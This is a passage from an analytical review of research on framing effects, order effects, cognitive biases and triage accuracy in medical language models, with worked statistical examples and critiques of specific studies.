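Graham and colleagues use invented answers to show that this fraction is easy to misread. A model that gets a question right eight times out of nine scores 1.0, the maximum, because its only error is a departure from its usual answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. Both have the same entropy, about 0.5 bits, but a patient would be much better off with the first. A high fraction means that a model's errors are mostly random, but it does not measure how many errors there are, so the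 spread and the distance from the right answer need separate figures.

### How opposite shifts cancel

An average over many cases can hide large presentation effects. If describing outcomes in terms of survival raises a model's recommendation of surgery by 40 points in one case and lowers it by 40 in another, the average shift is zero, even though the wording changed the recommendation in both. This can happen in practice, since Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro showed some effects in the opposite direction to physicians'.

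Averaging the shifts without their signs prevents the cancellation, but random variation then no longer averages out. With ten runs per version, the matching model would have an average unsigned shift of about 16 points despite having no framing effect. The average can be interpreted only by comparing it with the same calculation for two batches of answers to an identical prompt.

Cancellation also occurs when a cue helps in one place and harms in another. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to one of the two answers that a model was comparing. The typical decision model turned away from the answer with the citation. Its accuracy therefore rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The average of 81% and 41% is 61%, which would look like a minor loss of 5 points. A test with citations only on worse answers would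 have made the tendency look like good judgement. (Distrust of an invented citation may be reasonable, as Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge, but it has nothing to do with which answer was better.)

A medical test should therefore include both correct and incorrect suggested diagnoses, with a separate score for each. *FramingQA* similarly reports accuracy separately for wording that leans towards the correct answer and wording that leans towards an incorrect one.

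### Fewer biases, less flexible answers

*Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* (2025) measured all three quantities in medical cases. Researchers gave reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google ten scenarios, in versions designed to provoke cognitive biases. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The design resembles that of *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024), which also tested ten biases and concluded that a model's bias could be larger than a practising clinician's.

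The researchers measured bias as the discrepancy between a model's responses, which corresponds to the shift. They used Shannon entropy to measure intransigence, their term for giving nearly the same recommendation every time. They also compared the models' answers with those of 2,507 physicians and called the difference deviance, which corresponds to the distance.

One model removed six of the ten biases, but its recommendations were inflexible. Four biases persisted across the models:

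- The post hoc fallacy is crediting a treatment with an improvement merely because the improvement came afterwards.
- A decoy effect occurs when adding an inferior option changes the choice between the original two.
- The error named after Occam's razor is settling on a single diagnosis to explain everything when the patient has more than one disease.
- Hindsight bias is judging an earlier decision by an outcome that nobody could have known at the time.

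The models' answers also differed significantly from the physicians' in all ten scenarios.

The paper's subtitle attributes the improvement to "model intransigence", and the arithmetic makes that plausible. A model that recommends surgery every time shows no shift because wording cannot raise a probability above 100%, and a nearly certain model has little room to move. Suppose a change of wording triples the odds of recommending surgery. A model that starts at 50% moves to 75%, a shift of 25 points, while one that starts at 98% moves to 99.3%, a shift of 1.3 points. The wording affects the odds equally in both models, but only the undecided one would appear to have a framing effect.

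So the six biases may have disappeared because the model judged those cases better, or only because it had become too certain for the wording to affect its answers. One way to find out is to change the facts. If the patient in the surgery case now has severe lung disease and would probably not survive an operation, the recommendation should change. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for typed decision models, includes a similar control. Alongside harmless rewordings, it swaps the descriptions of the answer options, which should affect any model that takes account of them.

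The four remaining biases also show that the models were not completely rigid, since their answers differed between versions. However, not every discrepancy clearly violates invariance. *Post hoc bias in treatment decisions* describes a tired patient who takes vitamin B12 without a prescription. When the symptoms then improved slightly, 80 of 100 respondents would have continued the vitamin, compared with 33 of 100 when the symptoms stayed the same. Some shift is reasonable because a small improvement is weak evidence that the vitamin helps, so calling the 47-point difference a bias requires a judgement about how much the improvement should count. Hindsight raises a similar difficulty, because a bad outcome can be some evidence that the earlier decision was poor.

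### When answers should vary

Low entropy is a defect only in some cases. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline, and a model that recommended it in only 70% of runs would be dangerous, even though its entropy would be 0.88 bits, the same as the matching model's. A model that recommended it every time would have zero entropy, and its intransigence would not be a defect.

The concern is stronger for the 2025 experiment, which used nuanced scenarios where reasonable clinicians may differ. But random variation is a poor way for a model to express uncertainty. The matching model recommends surgery to three in ten identical patients, chosen at random. A model would be more useful if it told every patient that the choice is close and explained what it depends on. That answer would also have almost no entropy, so researchers need to know what a model repeats before they criticise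 it for repetition.

Forcing a model to choose can also create variation. Graham and colleagues point out that a coherent model may give conflicting answers because a question has more than one reasonable reading, or because the model has no clear preference. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between pairs of options. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. In a medical vignette, an option such as "either treatment is reasonable" would help show whether varying answers reflect indifference or instability.

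Entropy also depends on the temperature setting. If the matching model answers with a single word and the software always takes the most probable one, the model will never recommend surgery. Its entropy falls from 0.88 bits to zero and its distance changes from zero to −30 points, although its underlying probabilities have not changed.

The same setting can exaggerate a framing effect or hide it from the final answers. Probabilities of 55% and 10% become 100% and 0%, so a 45-point shift grows to 100 points. Probabilities of 45% and 10% both become 0%, so a 35-point shift disappears. In four of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the typical decision model's choice stayed the same on 19–24% of prompts although its probability had moved by more than 10 points.

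### Physicians as the reference

A model that differs from physicians is not necessarily wrong, because the share of physicians who choose an option does not make it right. If 30% recommend surgery, some may be out of date, and others may have reacted to the wording. *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* describes clinical guidelines as an attempt, from the start, to reduce variation in physicians' reasoning. A model that reproduced all of that variation would reproduce part of the problem guidelines are meant to solve.

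Other tests of medical AI use experts in a similar way. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a benchmark that gives a model a vignette, adds new data, and asks how the data change the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. The score depends on agreement with a panel of experts. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of ten models, at 67.8%. A panel is a sensible reference where no definitive answer exists, but a model could lose points for being right when most of the panel was wrong.

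Comparing a model's spread with physicians' is harder still, because a model's entropy reflects chance within one program, while a group's entropy may reflect disagreement between people. Each physician in a group that splits 30 to 70 might give the same recommendation every time. The closest human equivalent of repeated runs would be one physician answering the same case many times without remembering it.

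Disagreement between physicians also has a practical benefit that a random draw does not. A patient who doubts one physician's advice can ask another who has different training and experience. A model that never varies will repeat its recommendation when asked again, and if many hospitals use it, similar patients at all of them will get the same advice. This is better than varied care when the advice is right, but when it is wrong, the mistake affects many more patients. Rodman and Zwaan suggest that a visible discrepancy can prompt clinicians to think critically, and a model that never varies produces fewer discrepancies for them to notice.

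If physicians show a framing effect, no model can match them in both versions of a question and also be free of the effect. In the second-hand figures for the lung cancer experiment, 84% of physicians chose surgery when they read survival rates and 50% when they read death rates. A model that copied them exactly would have no deviance but a framing effect of 34 points. A model that chose surgery 67% of the time in both versions would have no framing effect, but would differ from the physicians by 17 points in each version.

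So removing a bias unavoidably produces some deviance when researchers measure it version by version. Deviance was statistically significant in all ten scenarios, but the differences may still be small, because a sample of 2,507 physicians can make even a modest difference significant. When a confirmed diagnosis or a trial comparing the treatments exists, it is a better reference because it does not change with the wording of the vignette.

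## Framing: the same facts in different words

The invariance principle applies only to equivalent descriptions of a case, so a researcher first has to decide which descriptions are equivalent. That is easy for survival and death rates. It is harder when one doctor writes that a patient "has" severe pain and another writes that the patient "insists" the pain is severe, because "insists" also suggests that the doctor doubts the patient's report.

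Probability theory offers a usable definition. A difference in wording is pure framing if it does not change the probability of disease for a reader who already has the facts:

P(disease | facts, wording) = P(disease | facts)

The same test applies to the outcome of a treatment. If the wording is equally likely whatever the outcome, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should leave the odds unchanged. Otherwise the wording is evidence about the outcome, and a model would be wrong to ignore it.

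### Ten pairs of vignettes

Wang and Redelmeier tested GPT-4 and Gemini-1.0-Pro, both long superseded. They wrote two versions of a vignette for each of ten cognitive biases. They prompted the model to answer as one of 500 invented clinicians, who differed in specialty, years of experience, gender and place of practice. The model answered both versions of all ten vignettes in free text for each clinician.

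GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten. The abstract gives figures for three of these and for the exception, base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test:

| Bias | Difference between the versions | Answer counted | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Survival rates / death rates | Recommends lung cancer surgery | 75% / 12% |
| Primacy | Opens with coughing up blood / with chronic lung disease | Lists pulmonary embolism as a possibility | 100% / 26% |
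| Hindsight | Patient later died / recovered | Rates the same emergency treatment as inappropriate | 85% / 0% |
| Base-rate neglect | Disease is common / rare | Corrects for false positives | 94% / 93% |

GPT-4's framing gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 for physicians in earlier research. Its odds of recommending surgery were 22 times higher in the survival version than in the mortality version, compared with about five times higher for physicians, based on second-hand figures of 84% and 50%. Most of the difference between GPT-4 and the physicians came from the mortality version, where GPT-4 recommended surgery 38 points less often than the physicians chose it. In the survival version, it recommended surgery 9 points less often.

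Comparing a survival-rate version with a death-rate version cannot show whether survival rates attract readers to surgery or death rates put them off. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* describes an experiment on people in which some participants read a third version with both sets of figures. They and the participants who read only survival rates were more inclined to choose surgery than those who read only death rates. This suggests that reading death rates alone puts people off surgery. Researchers could easily give a model the third version too.

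All 500 invented clinicians read the same lung cancer case, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. Their characteristics also made little difference. GPT-4 was slightly more biased when answering as a family physician and slightly less biased as a geriatrician, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Petrova writes that both versions of each vignette contained the same clinical facts. If so, the primacy result is a large order effect. The order might carry a little information, since a case note usually opens with the patient's main complaint. But leaving embolism out of 74% of the answers is hard to defend, because GPT-4 only had to list it as a possibility and coughing up blood is a warning sign of it wherever it appears in the note.

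The facts differed between versions of the hindsight and base-rate vignettes, so identical answers are the wrong standard for them. In the hindsight pair, the patient died in one version and recovered in the other. A death may justify some suspicion of the treatment, but hardly enough to raise the share of unfavourable ratings from zero to 85%.

In the base-rate pair, the answer *should* change. Suppose a test detects 90% of infections and gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. Where 1% of people are infected, a positive result means a 15% chance of infection, but where 30% are infected, it means an 89% chance. GPT-4 adjusted for the base rate in this way almost every time in both versions.

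Gemini, by contrast, showed no framing effect in the lung cancer vignette. It was also less likely to order a test when someone pressed for it, whereas clinicians tend to give in.

### Stigmatising language in clinical notes

Clinicians constantly choose how to describe patients in their notes. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether those choices affect nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Clinical experts wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. The researchers then replaced up to 21 passages in each note with stigmatising ones. Seven of the 21 expressed doubt about the patient, seven blamed them, and seven maligned their character.

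The models chose among four treatment plans, listed in random order. The most comprehensive plan scored 100, the least comprehensive 0, and the other two 50. The researchers also varied details such as the patient's name, age, gender and race to produce 128 versions of each note.

Stigmatising language moved all nine models towards less intensive treatment, although some models' choices stayed fairly stable for some diseases. One stigmatising sentence lowered the average score significantly, and more sentences lowered it further. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment. The effect was strongest in fibromyalgia, where laboratory tests and scans are normal and a doctor must rely heavily on the patient's account. The language of the notes mattered much more than the patient's race or gender.

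Huang and colleagues write that they changed only the subjective framing and kept objective measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results identical. However, the pairs of notes they publish differ in more than tone:

| Neutral note | Stigmatising note | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | Almost only the tone |
| "has remained abstinent from alcohol" | "claims to have remained abstinent from alcohol" | The writer now doubts a fact that matters for a liver transplant |
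| "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | How often it happens, and that he runs out |
| "seems distressed" | "has been cussing at nurse" | A sign of distress disappears and an incident appears |

The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of framing and information. If a model is less willing to refer a patient for a transplant because the doctor doubts his abstinence, it is responding to testimony from someone who met him. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often such doubts are right. Huang and colleagues chose diseases for which research has documented unfair doubts, such as the unfounded suspicion that people with sickle cell disease are seeking drugs. It would also be hard to justify giving patients weaker pain relief because they swore at a nurse.

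Another limitation is that the score rewards doing more, which is not always better for the patient. Still, the change went in the same direction across nine models and four diseases, which is good evidence that the way clinicians write affects the treatment that models recommend. Repeating the test with only replacements like the one in the table's top row would show how much of the effect comes from framing alone. The models also ran with their written-out reasoning off or at its minimum, so the results may not apply to the same models with full reasoning.

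### The patient's voice

Models may be easier to sway with notes written for an experiment than with real patient records. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, used the records of 67 real patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. Doctors can leave it alone, fill it with coils from inside the artery, or open the skull and clip it. The researchers presented each case as a clinician's summary, as a neutral account in the patient's own voice, and in two versions that added the patient's fear, one of treatment and the other of going without it. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro about each version five times and took the majority answer.

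When a model gave a definite answer to both wordings of a case, it recommended the same option 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the comparison. But some of the changes went in only one direction, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. When the neutral account was in the patient's voice, Gemini withdrew a recommendation to treat in seven cases and never added one. GPT-5.4 switched from recommending clipping to recommending coiling in seven cases and never did the reverse.

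Writing the question in the patient's voice changes almost nothing but the framing, since the aneurysm is the same whoever describes it. A model might reasonably explain the options more gently to a patient, but it should not prefer a different operation. When patients were afraid of treatment, Claude moved from recommending it to a noncommittal answer in ten cases and never moved the other way. This shift is not obviously a bias, because a patient's wishes, unlike the voice of the question, are relevant to such a close decision.

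Narayan and colleagues also checked whether the changes brought the models closer to the hospital specialist team's decisions. Putting the case in the patient's voice produced 20 changes towards the team's choice and 18 away from it. Adding fear produced 10 towards and 18 away. They interpret the second split as a drift away from expert opinion, but chance alone would often produce a split at least that uneven among 28 changes.

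### When the setting changes the right answer

A prompt can also leave the patient's details alone and change where the case supposedly comes from. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the written histories and image descriptions from 322 quiz cases in the journal *Radiology*. It had to name the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives. One prompt mentioned no setting, another explained that these were quiz cases, and another placed the patient in a primary care clinic:

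| Setting in the prompt | Correct diagnosis named first | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 64.9% |
| Quiz | 60.2% | 70.2% |
| Primary care | 52.8% | 59.9% |

With the quiz prompt, the correct diagnosis was among the model's three in 70.2% of cases, up from 64.9%. The gain in correct first choices was smaller and not statistically significant. The prompt also stated that rare diseases, unusual presentations and look-alikes were more likely than usual, so the model did not have to infer this from the word "quiz", to which the gain is usually attributed.

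Nothing about the patient changes between these prompts, but the probability of each disease does. Suppose that the findings are 20 times as common in a rare disease as in a common one that resembles it. If a primary care doctor sees one patient with the rare disease for every 200 with the common one, the odds after the findings are:

1/200 × 20 = 1/10

In the clinic, the rare disease has a probability of about 9%. If quiz editors choose one rare case for every two common ones, the odds of the rare disease become 1/2 × 20 = 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. The correct diagnosis is the common disease in the clinic and the rare one in the quiz. A model that gave the same answer in both settings would be showing a bias called base-rate neglect.

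By this reasoning, the lower score in the primary care condition does not show a bias either. The researchers had given the model a false setting, and even a perfect reasoner who believed it would have missed more of the rare diseases. In one case, Claude correctly ranked a glomus tumour of the breast first when the prompt mentioned no setting. When the prompt said the patient was in primary care, Claude listed angiolipoma, fibroadenoma and breast cancer instead.

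Such a shift is sound only if the setting affects how common the diseases are and the model changes its probabilities by the right amount. Fukushima and colleagues show a change in the right direction, but they recorded diagnoses, not probabilities, so their results cannot show whether Claude adjusted too much or too little. They also acknowledge that the published cases may have been in Claude's training data. If so, the mention of a quiz might have helped the model retrieve an answer it had learned, without reasoning about rare diseases.

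### A true detail that points the wrong way

A true fact about a patient can mislead. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar wrote cases in which one diagnosis was most probable, then added a detail that brought a less probable one to mind. In their example, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, cough and aching muscles for five days, and the added detail is that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago. The researchers' answer is a common respiratory infection with or without the trip, but the trip makes malaria a tempting answer.

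They tested 22 models available in June 2026 and 47 physicians, medical students and other clinicians on 21 such cases. The percentages choosing the tempting diagnosis were:

| | Without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and students | 2.0% | 27.8% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% | 59.4% |

Travel to a country with malaria is relevant information, so these changes are not framing effects. It is hard to tell from the percentages whether the models gave the trip too much weight, because participants had to name the single most probable diagnosis. If the trip raises the odds of malaria against a respiratory infection from 1:50 to 1:2, the infection is still the better answer and no model should switch, but if it raises them to 2:1, every model should. A jump from 0% to 100% could therefore be entirely wrong or entirely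 right, depending on how strong the evidence is.

Nadkarni and Omar had physicians check that the tempting diagnosis never became the most probable one. As outside support, they cite the participants, who chose the intended answer 86.3% of the time. But that figure comes from the versions without the detail. The dispute is about the versions with it, where participants chose the intended answer only 54.6% of the time.

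The effect was also much larger in the 21 shared cases than in the researchers' full set of 100. Among the 20 models in the main group, the rate of the tempting diagnosis rose from 1.6% to 88.7% in the shared cases and from 23.1% to 57.9% in the full set. The models still seem to respond more strongly to a salient detail than clinicians do. To show that they respond *too* strongly, the researchers would need to know how common each disease actually is among, for example, young men with a cough and fever who have just returned from Nigeria.

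### A friend or relative's remark

A remark by someone close to the patient is harder to classify than travel, because it may contain an observation or only an opinion. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested such remarks on OpenAI's consumer health tool. They wrote 60 vignettes and ran each in 16 versions, varying race, sex, barriers to care and whether a remark was present, with two options for each. The remark was either false reassurance, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", or a false alarm. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

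In half of the vignettes, physicians had judged two neighbouring levels to be reasonable. In these borderline cases, the recommended level shifted in 8 of 240 answers without a remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). The rate of shifts rose fourfold, or by 10 percentage points. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is easy to misread as a twelvefold increase in shifts.

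Even the odds calculated directly from those counts rise only about 4.5 times. The larger figure probably comes from the researchers' statistical model, which allows some vignettes to be more changeable than others. Suppose 18.5% of the borderline vignettes are changeable and the rest never shift. If a remark raises the rate of shifts among the changeable vignettes from 18% to 72%, the odds for that group rise 11.7 times, while the overall rate rises from 3.3% to 13.3%. A ratio of 11.7 can therefore describe a strong effect in a few vignettes and no effect in most.

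Of the 40 shifts, counting those with and without a remark, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more. Of the 32 answers that shifted with a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians considered acceptable. Remarks had no significant effect in the vignettes with a single correct level. Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect either, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out important differences.

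In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) later gave other models all 16 versions of the same prompts for two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions, and its answers varied most when the prompt included a remark. This hints that remarks can matter in clear emergencies too, but two cases are weak evidence, and a physician who reviewed answers for the researchers disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department.

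Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that a change in answer format can look like a change in judgement. They rewrote the original study's emergency vignettes as messages from patients and gave them to six models. The models' answers were scored as recommending less than emergency care 20.8% of the time when they had to reply with a single letter, and 50.0% of the time when they replied freely to the same messages. The free replies scored this way still told patients to be seen the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if, for instance, a blood sugar reading was high. The scoring counted this advice as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". A test of framing should therefore keep the answer format the same in both versions, or the scoring may produce a difference that looks like a framing effect.

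Whether a model should respond to a friend's reassurance depends on what the friend knows. Someone who has watched the patient all day may have noticed that he is eating and talking normally. Suppose such a person is slightly less likely to offer reassurance when the illness is dangerous, so that the remark has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. The remark would then lower an 11% probability of danger to 9%, and a 60% probability to 55%. If the threshold for emergency care is 10%, the remark rightly changes the recommendation for the borderline patient but not for the clearly ill one. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar pattern.

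If the friend has only heard the symptoms over the phone, and the prompt already lists them, the friend's remark has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change the recommendation. In the experiment the ratio was exactly 1, because the researchers added remarks to every vignette regardless of how ill the patient was. A single prompt could not show this, just as Claude's quiz could not show that its cases did not come from a primary care clinic. Researchers could separate sound updating from bias by varying who makes the remark. Reassurance from a nurse who has examined the patient should count for more than reassurance from a friend who has not seen him. If both change the recommendation equally often, the model is responding to the reassuring words and not to what the speaker could know.

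## The order of evidence within a case

The order of findings in a written case usually gives very little information about the patient, whereas a friend's reassurance may give some. It is therefore hard to defend a change in diagnosis when only the order has changed. Such order effects are also easy to misidentify, because three kinds of experiment involve order and they measure different things.

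The direct test is to give the model the same complete case several times, changing only the order of the facts. The model receives every fact before it answers, so any change in its answers beyond random variation is an order effect.

Other researchers reveal a case turn by turn and let the model answer or wait after each new fact. An answer after the tenth fact can reasonably differ from an answer after the third, because the model has more evidence by then. These experiments mainly detect premature answering, which means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence is sufficient.

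Reordering the answer options, for example by moving pulmonary embolism from option A to option D, does not change the evidence in the case. A model that then chooses a different diagnosis is responding to the layout of the question. This effect has been small in medical tests of newer models.

Even when an order effect is real, researchers can't tell whether it is primacy or recency unless they know which findings support the diagnosis and which count against it. Bergus and colleagues could identify recency in physicians because the history in their vignette favoured infection and the laboratory results counted against it. A fall in accuracy after the findings are shuffled could come from either primacy or recency.

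### Shuffling hospital records

In an early test of the effect of order, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, gave three models built on Meta's Llama 2 the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain. The patients had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The patient's history always came first, followed by the physical examination, laboratory results and scan reports in all six possible orders.

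Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 percentage points depending on the order of the evidence. The largest ranges for the other two models were 7.9 points for OASST and 5.4 points for WizardLM, both on cholecystitis.

Chance can produce part of such a range, because six scores will rarely all be equal. If a model's answer for each of the 648 cholecystitis patients were a coin flip, six runs would typically span about 5 points. Real answers vary less than coin flips. Random variation could still account for a good part of WizardLM's range, but not for a range of 18 points.

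The best order for each model differed from disease to disease, but a model could still have consistently favored one end of the text. Scan reports helped the models most for every disease except pancreatitis, for which laboratory results helped most. A model that always gave extra weight to whatever came first could therefore do best with laboratory results first for pancreatitis and scans first for another disease. Hager and colleagues measured accuracy, not which findings influenced the model, so they showed an order effect but didn't establish primacy or recency.

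These models were also unreliable in other ways. Asking Llama 2 Chat for the "primary" instead of the "final" diagnosis raised its accuracy on pancreatitis by 8.7 points. The three models recognised high laboratory results as high only 24% to 77% of the time, even with the normal range beside them. Their sensitivity to order may therefore be weak evidence about models that can interpret laboratory results correctly.

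### Triage one exchange at a time

A triage nurse builds up a patient's record in steps, asking why the patient has come, taking measurements and asking more questions. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (September 2026), Srirag, Zhao and colleagues imitated this process by using language models to turn 425 real emergency department records into simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations.

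Six models had to place each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale of urgency. Level 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately, and level 2 is for those at high risk, in severe pain or confused. The other levels depend on how many kinds of resources, such as blood tests or scans, the patient will need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5.

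The models assessed each conversation at five checkpoints. The first came after four turns, which covered the patient's main reason for coming (the chief complaint). The others came after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the remaining turns. Each checkpoint was a separate prompt that contained the conversation so far but not the model's earlier answers.

Srirag and colleagues scored the answers with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more than small ones:

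κ = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error expected by chance)

The error is the square of the number of levels between the model's answer and the correct one, so missing by one level counts as 1, by two as 4 and by four as 16. The error expected by chance is the average when the model's answers are matched to the patients at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose each level has the same number of patients and a rater uses all five levels equally often. The squared error expected by chance is then 4. If the rater is right about half of the patients and one level out for the rest, the average squared error is 0.5, and kappa is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.88.

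The models' scores for the same 425 patients were:

| | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |

Reading the rest of the conversation did not improve the models' performance. Only the two Qwen models changed by more than chance would explain, and they got worse. Performance still plateaued when the models were asked to reason or plan first, or when the answer was chosen by majority vote over five responses.

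Scores were higher on the conversations that clinicians wrote, ranging from 0.41 to 0.69 across models and checkpoints. Again, no model did detectably better with the whole conversation than with only the first four turns. But the set is small (50 conversations according to the text, 40 according to some captions), so the researchers could have missed a moderate improvement.

The gap between the complete record and the whole conversation is not an order effect, since a list of recorded facts and a dialogue differ in much more than sequence. A simulated conversation might also leave out something that the record contains. But clinicians managed well with the conversations. In a further experiment on 50 of the simulated ones, the models and three clinicians could decide at each checkpoint whether to commit to a level or wait. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295 and the worst 0.009. The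 clinicians usually waited longer and scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, although their emergency experience ranged from only three months to two years. (The abstract gives 0.929 as the highest score, but the table of results gives 0.943.)

Early commitment cannot fully explain the models' poor scores. When Gemma-4-31B had to answer after four turns, it scored 0.473 on the full set of conversations, well above 0.295. The lower score is imprecise because it comes from a smaller sample, and it was measured with the option to wait, which changed the task.

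A better explanation for at least part of the plateau is that the models mostly answered 2 or 3. Suppose a model used only those two levels to rate equal numbers of patients from each of the five levels. Its best strategy would be to rate patients from levels 1 and 2 as 2 and everyone else as 3. Its average squared error would be 1.2, against 2.4 expected by chance, so its kappa could not exceed 0.5, even though it never ranked a less urgent patient above a more urgent one. No model scored above 0.5 on the simulated conversations at any checkpoint.

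This clustering is closer to a consistent bias than to an order effect. Every model underestimated the urgency of level 1 patients at every checkpoint, and the models agreed with each other more than with the correct levels. On the simulated conversations, the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.71 to 0.73.

### Whether the models anchored

Srirag and colleagues attribute the plateau to anchoring on the chief complaint. If they are right, giving a model a different starting point should change its final answer. Their six altered versions of the conversations make it possible to check this. The researchers shuffled the exchanges, deleted the first four turns, or moved those turns to the end. They also deleted the stretch between the first and second checkpoints, the stretch between the second and third, or both.

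The table gives the range of changes in kappa across the six models on the simulated conversations:

| Alteration | At the first checkpoint | At the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges jumbled | −0.253 to −0.092 | −0.025 to +0.018 |
| Chief complaint deleted | −0.206 to −0.026 | −0.089 to −0.010 |
| Chief complaint moved to the end | Same as deleted | −0.034 to +0.013 |
| Later stretches deleted | −0.004 to +0.020 | −0.023 to +0.012 |

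With the complaint moved to the end, every model returned to about its original score once it had read the whole conversation. The complaint's content was useful, but it did not have to come first. This is evidence against anchoring in the usual sense, because an anchored model would have stayed too close to whatever replaced the complaint at the start.

Jumbling isolates the effect of order only at the last checkpoint, where the model has all the same facts in a different order. There, its effect was indistinguishable from zero in all six models. Jumbling did the most damage at the first checkpoint, which Srirag and colleagues interpret as a sign that whatever comes first fixes the decision, as in anchoring. But at that checkpoint, jumbling also changes which facts the model has. A model that reads four turns about medication and past illnesses may not yet know why the patient came.

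On the clinicians' conversations, GPT-5.5 scored 0.089 lower at the last checkpoint after jumbling, and the confidence interval just excluded zero. However, its score at the first checkpoint moved by as much as 0.084 when the researchers deleted only later turns, which it had not yet read. Random variation could therefore plausibly explain the drop.

The models did not depend heavily on the complaint's content either. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.473 with the complaint alone, 0.457 with the whole conversation and 0.447 with everything except the complaint. Deleting the complaint did lower the final scores of three models by 0.040 to 0.089, more than chance would explain. But later turns often reveal the complaint indirectly, and all six models could draft a reasonable version of it from those turns. Because of this redundancy, deleting one part of a conversation cannot show precisely which part a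 model used.

Some reliance on the complaint is also correct. Under the Emergency Severity Index, the complaint and the first vital signs largely determine whether a patient belongs in level 1 or 2. The later turns matter more for predicting how many resources the remaining patients will need, so the models should have improved at that prediction as the conversation went on.

The models could find relevant facts in those turns. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs that came after the complaint, the two agreed on an average of 3.8 per simulated conversation for level 1 patients and 1.8 for level 5 patients. To see what the models did with such evidence, the researchers measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability:

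surprisal = −ln P(correct level)

Surprisal is zero when a model is certain of the correct level and 1.61 when it guesses evenly among five levels. In the four models with downloadable weights, average surprisal rose by between 0.74 and 1.82 over the simulated conversations. For Qwen-3.5-9B, it rose from 2.22 to 2.96, meaning the probability of the correct level fell from about 11% to 5%. On average, the models' probabilities therefore moved away from the correct level, whereas a model that failed to adjust would have had constant surprisal.

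The average exaggerates how many answers got worse, though, because confident mistakes raise it the most. Suppose the probability of the correct level rises from 60% to 90% for one patient and falls from 10% to 1% for another. The average surprisal rises from 1.41 to 2.36, although the model is still right about the first patient and wrong about the second. The triage models may likewise have kept most of their answers and become more certain of them. On the clinicians' conversations, surprisal rose in three of the models and fell in Gemma-4-E4B.

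The study shows that the models made poor use of later evidence, but it does not show primacy. Opposite changes for different patients could cancel out in kappa, though, and counting how many individual answers changed would show whether this happened.

### When a model can answer too soon

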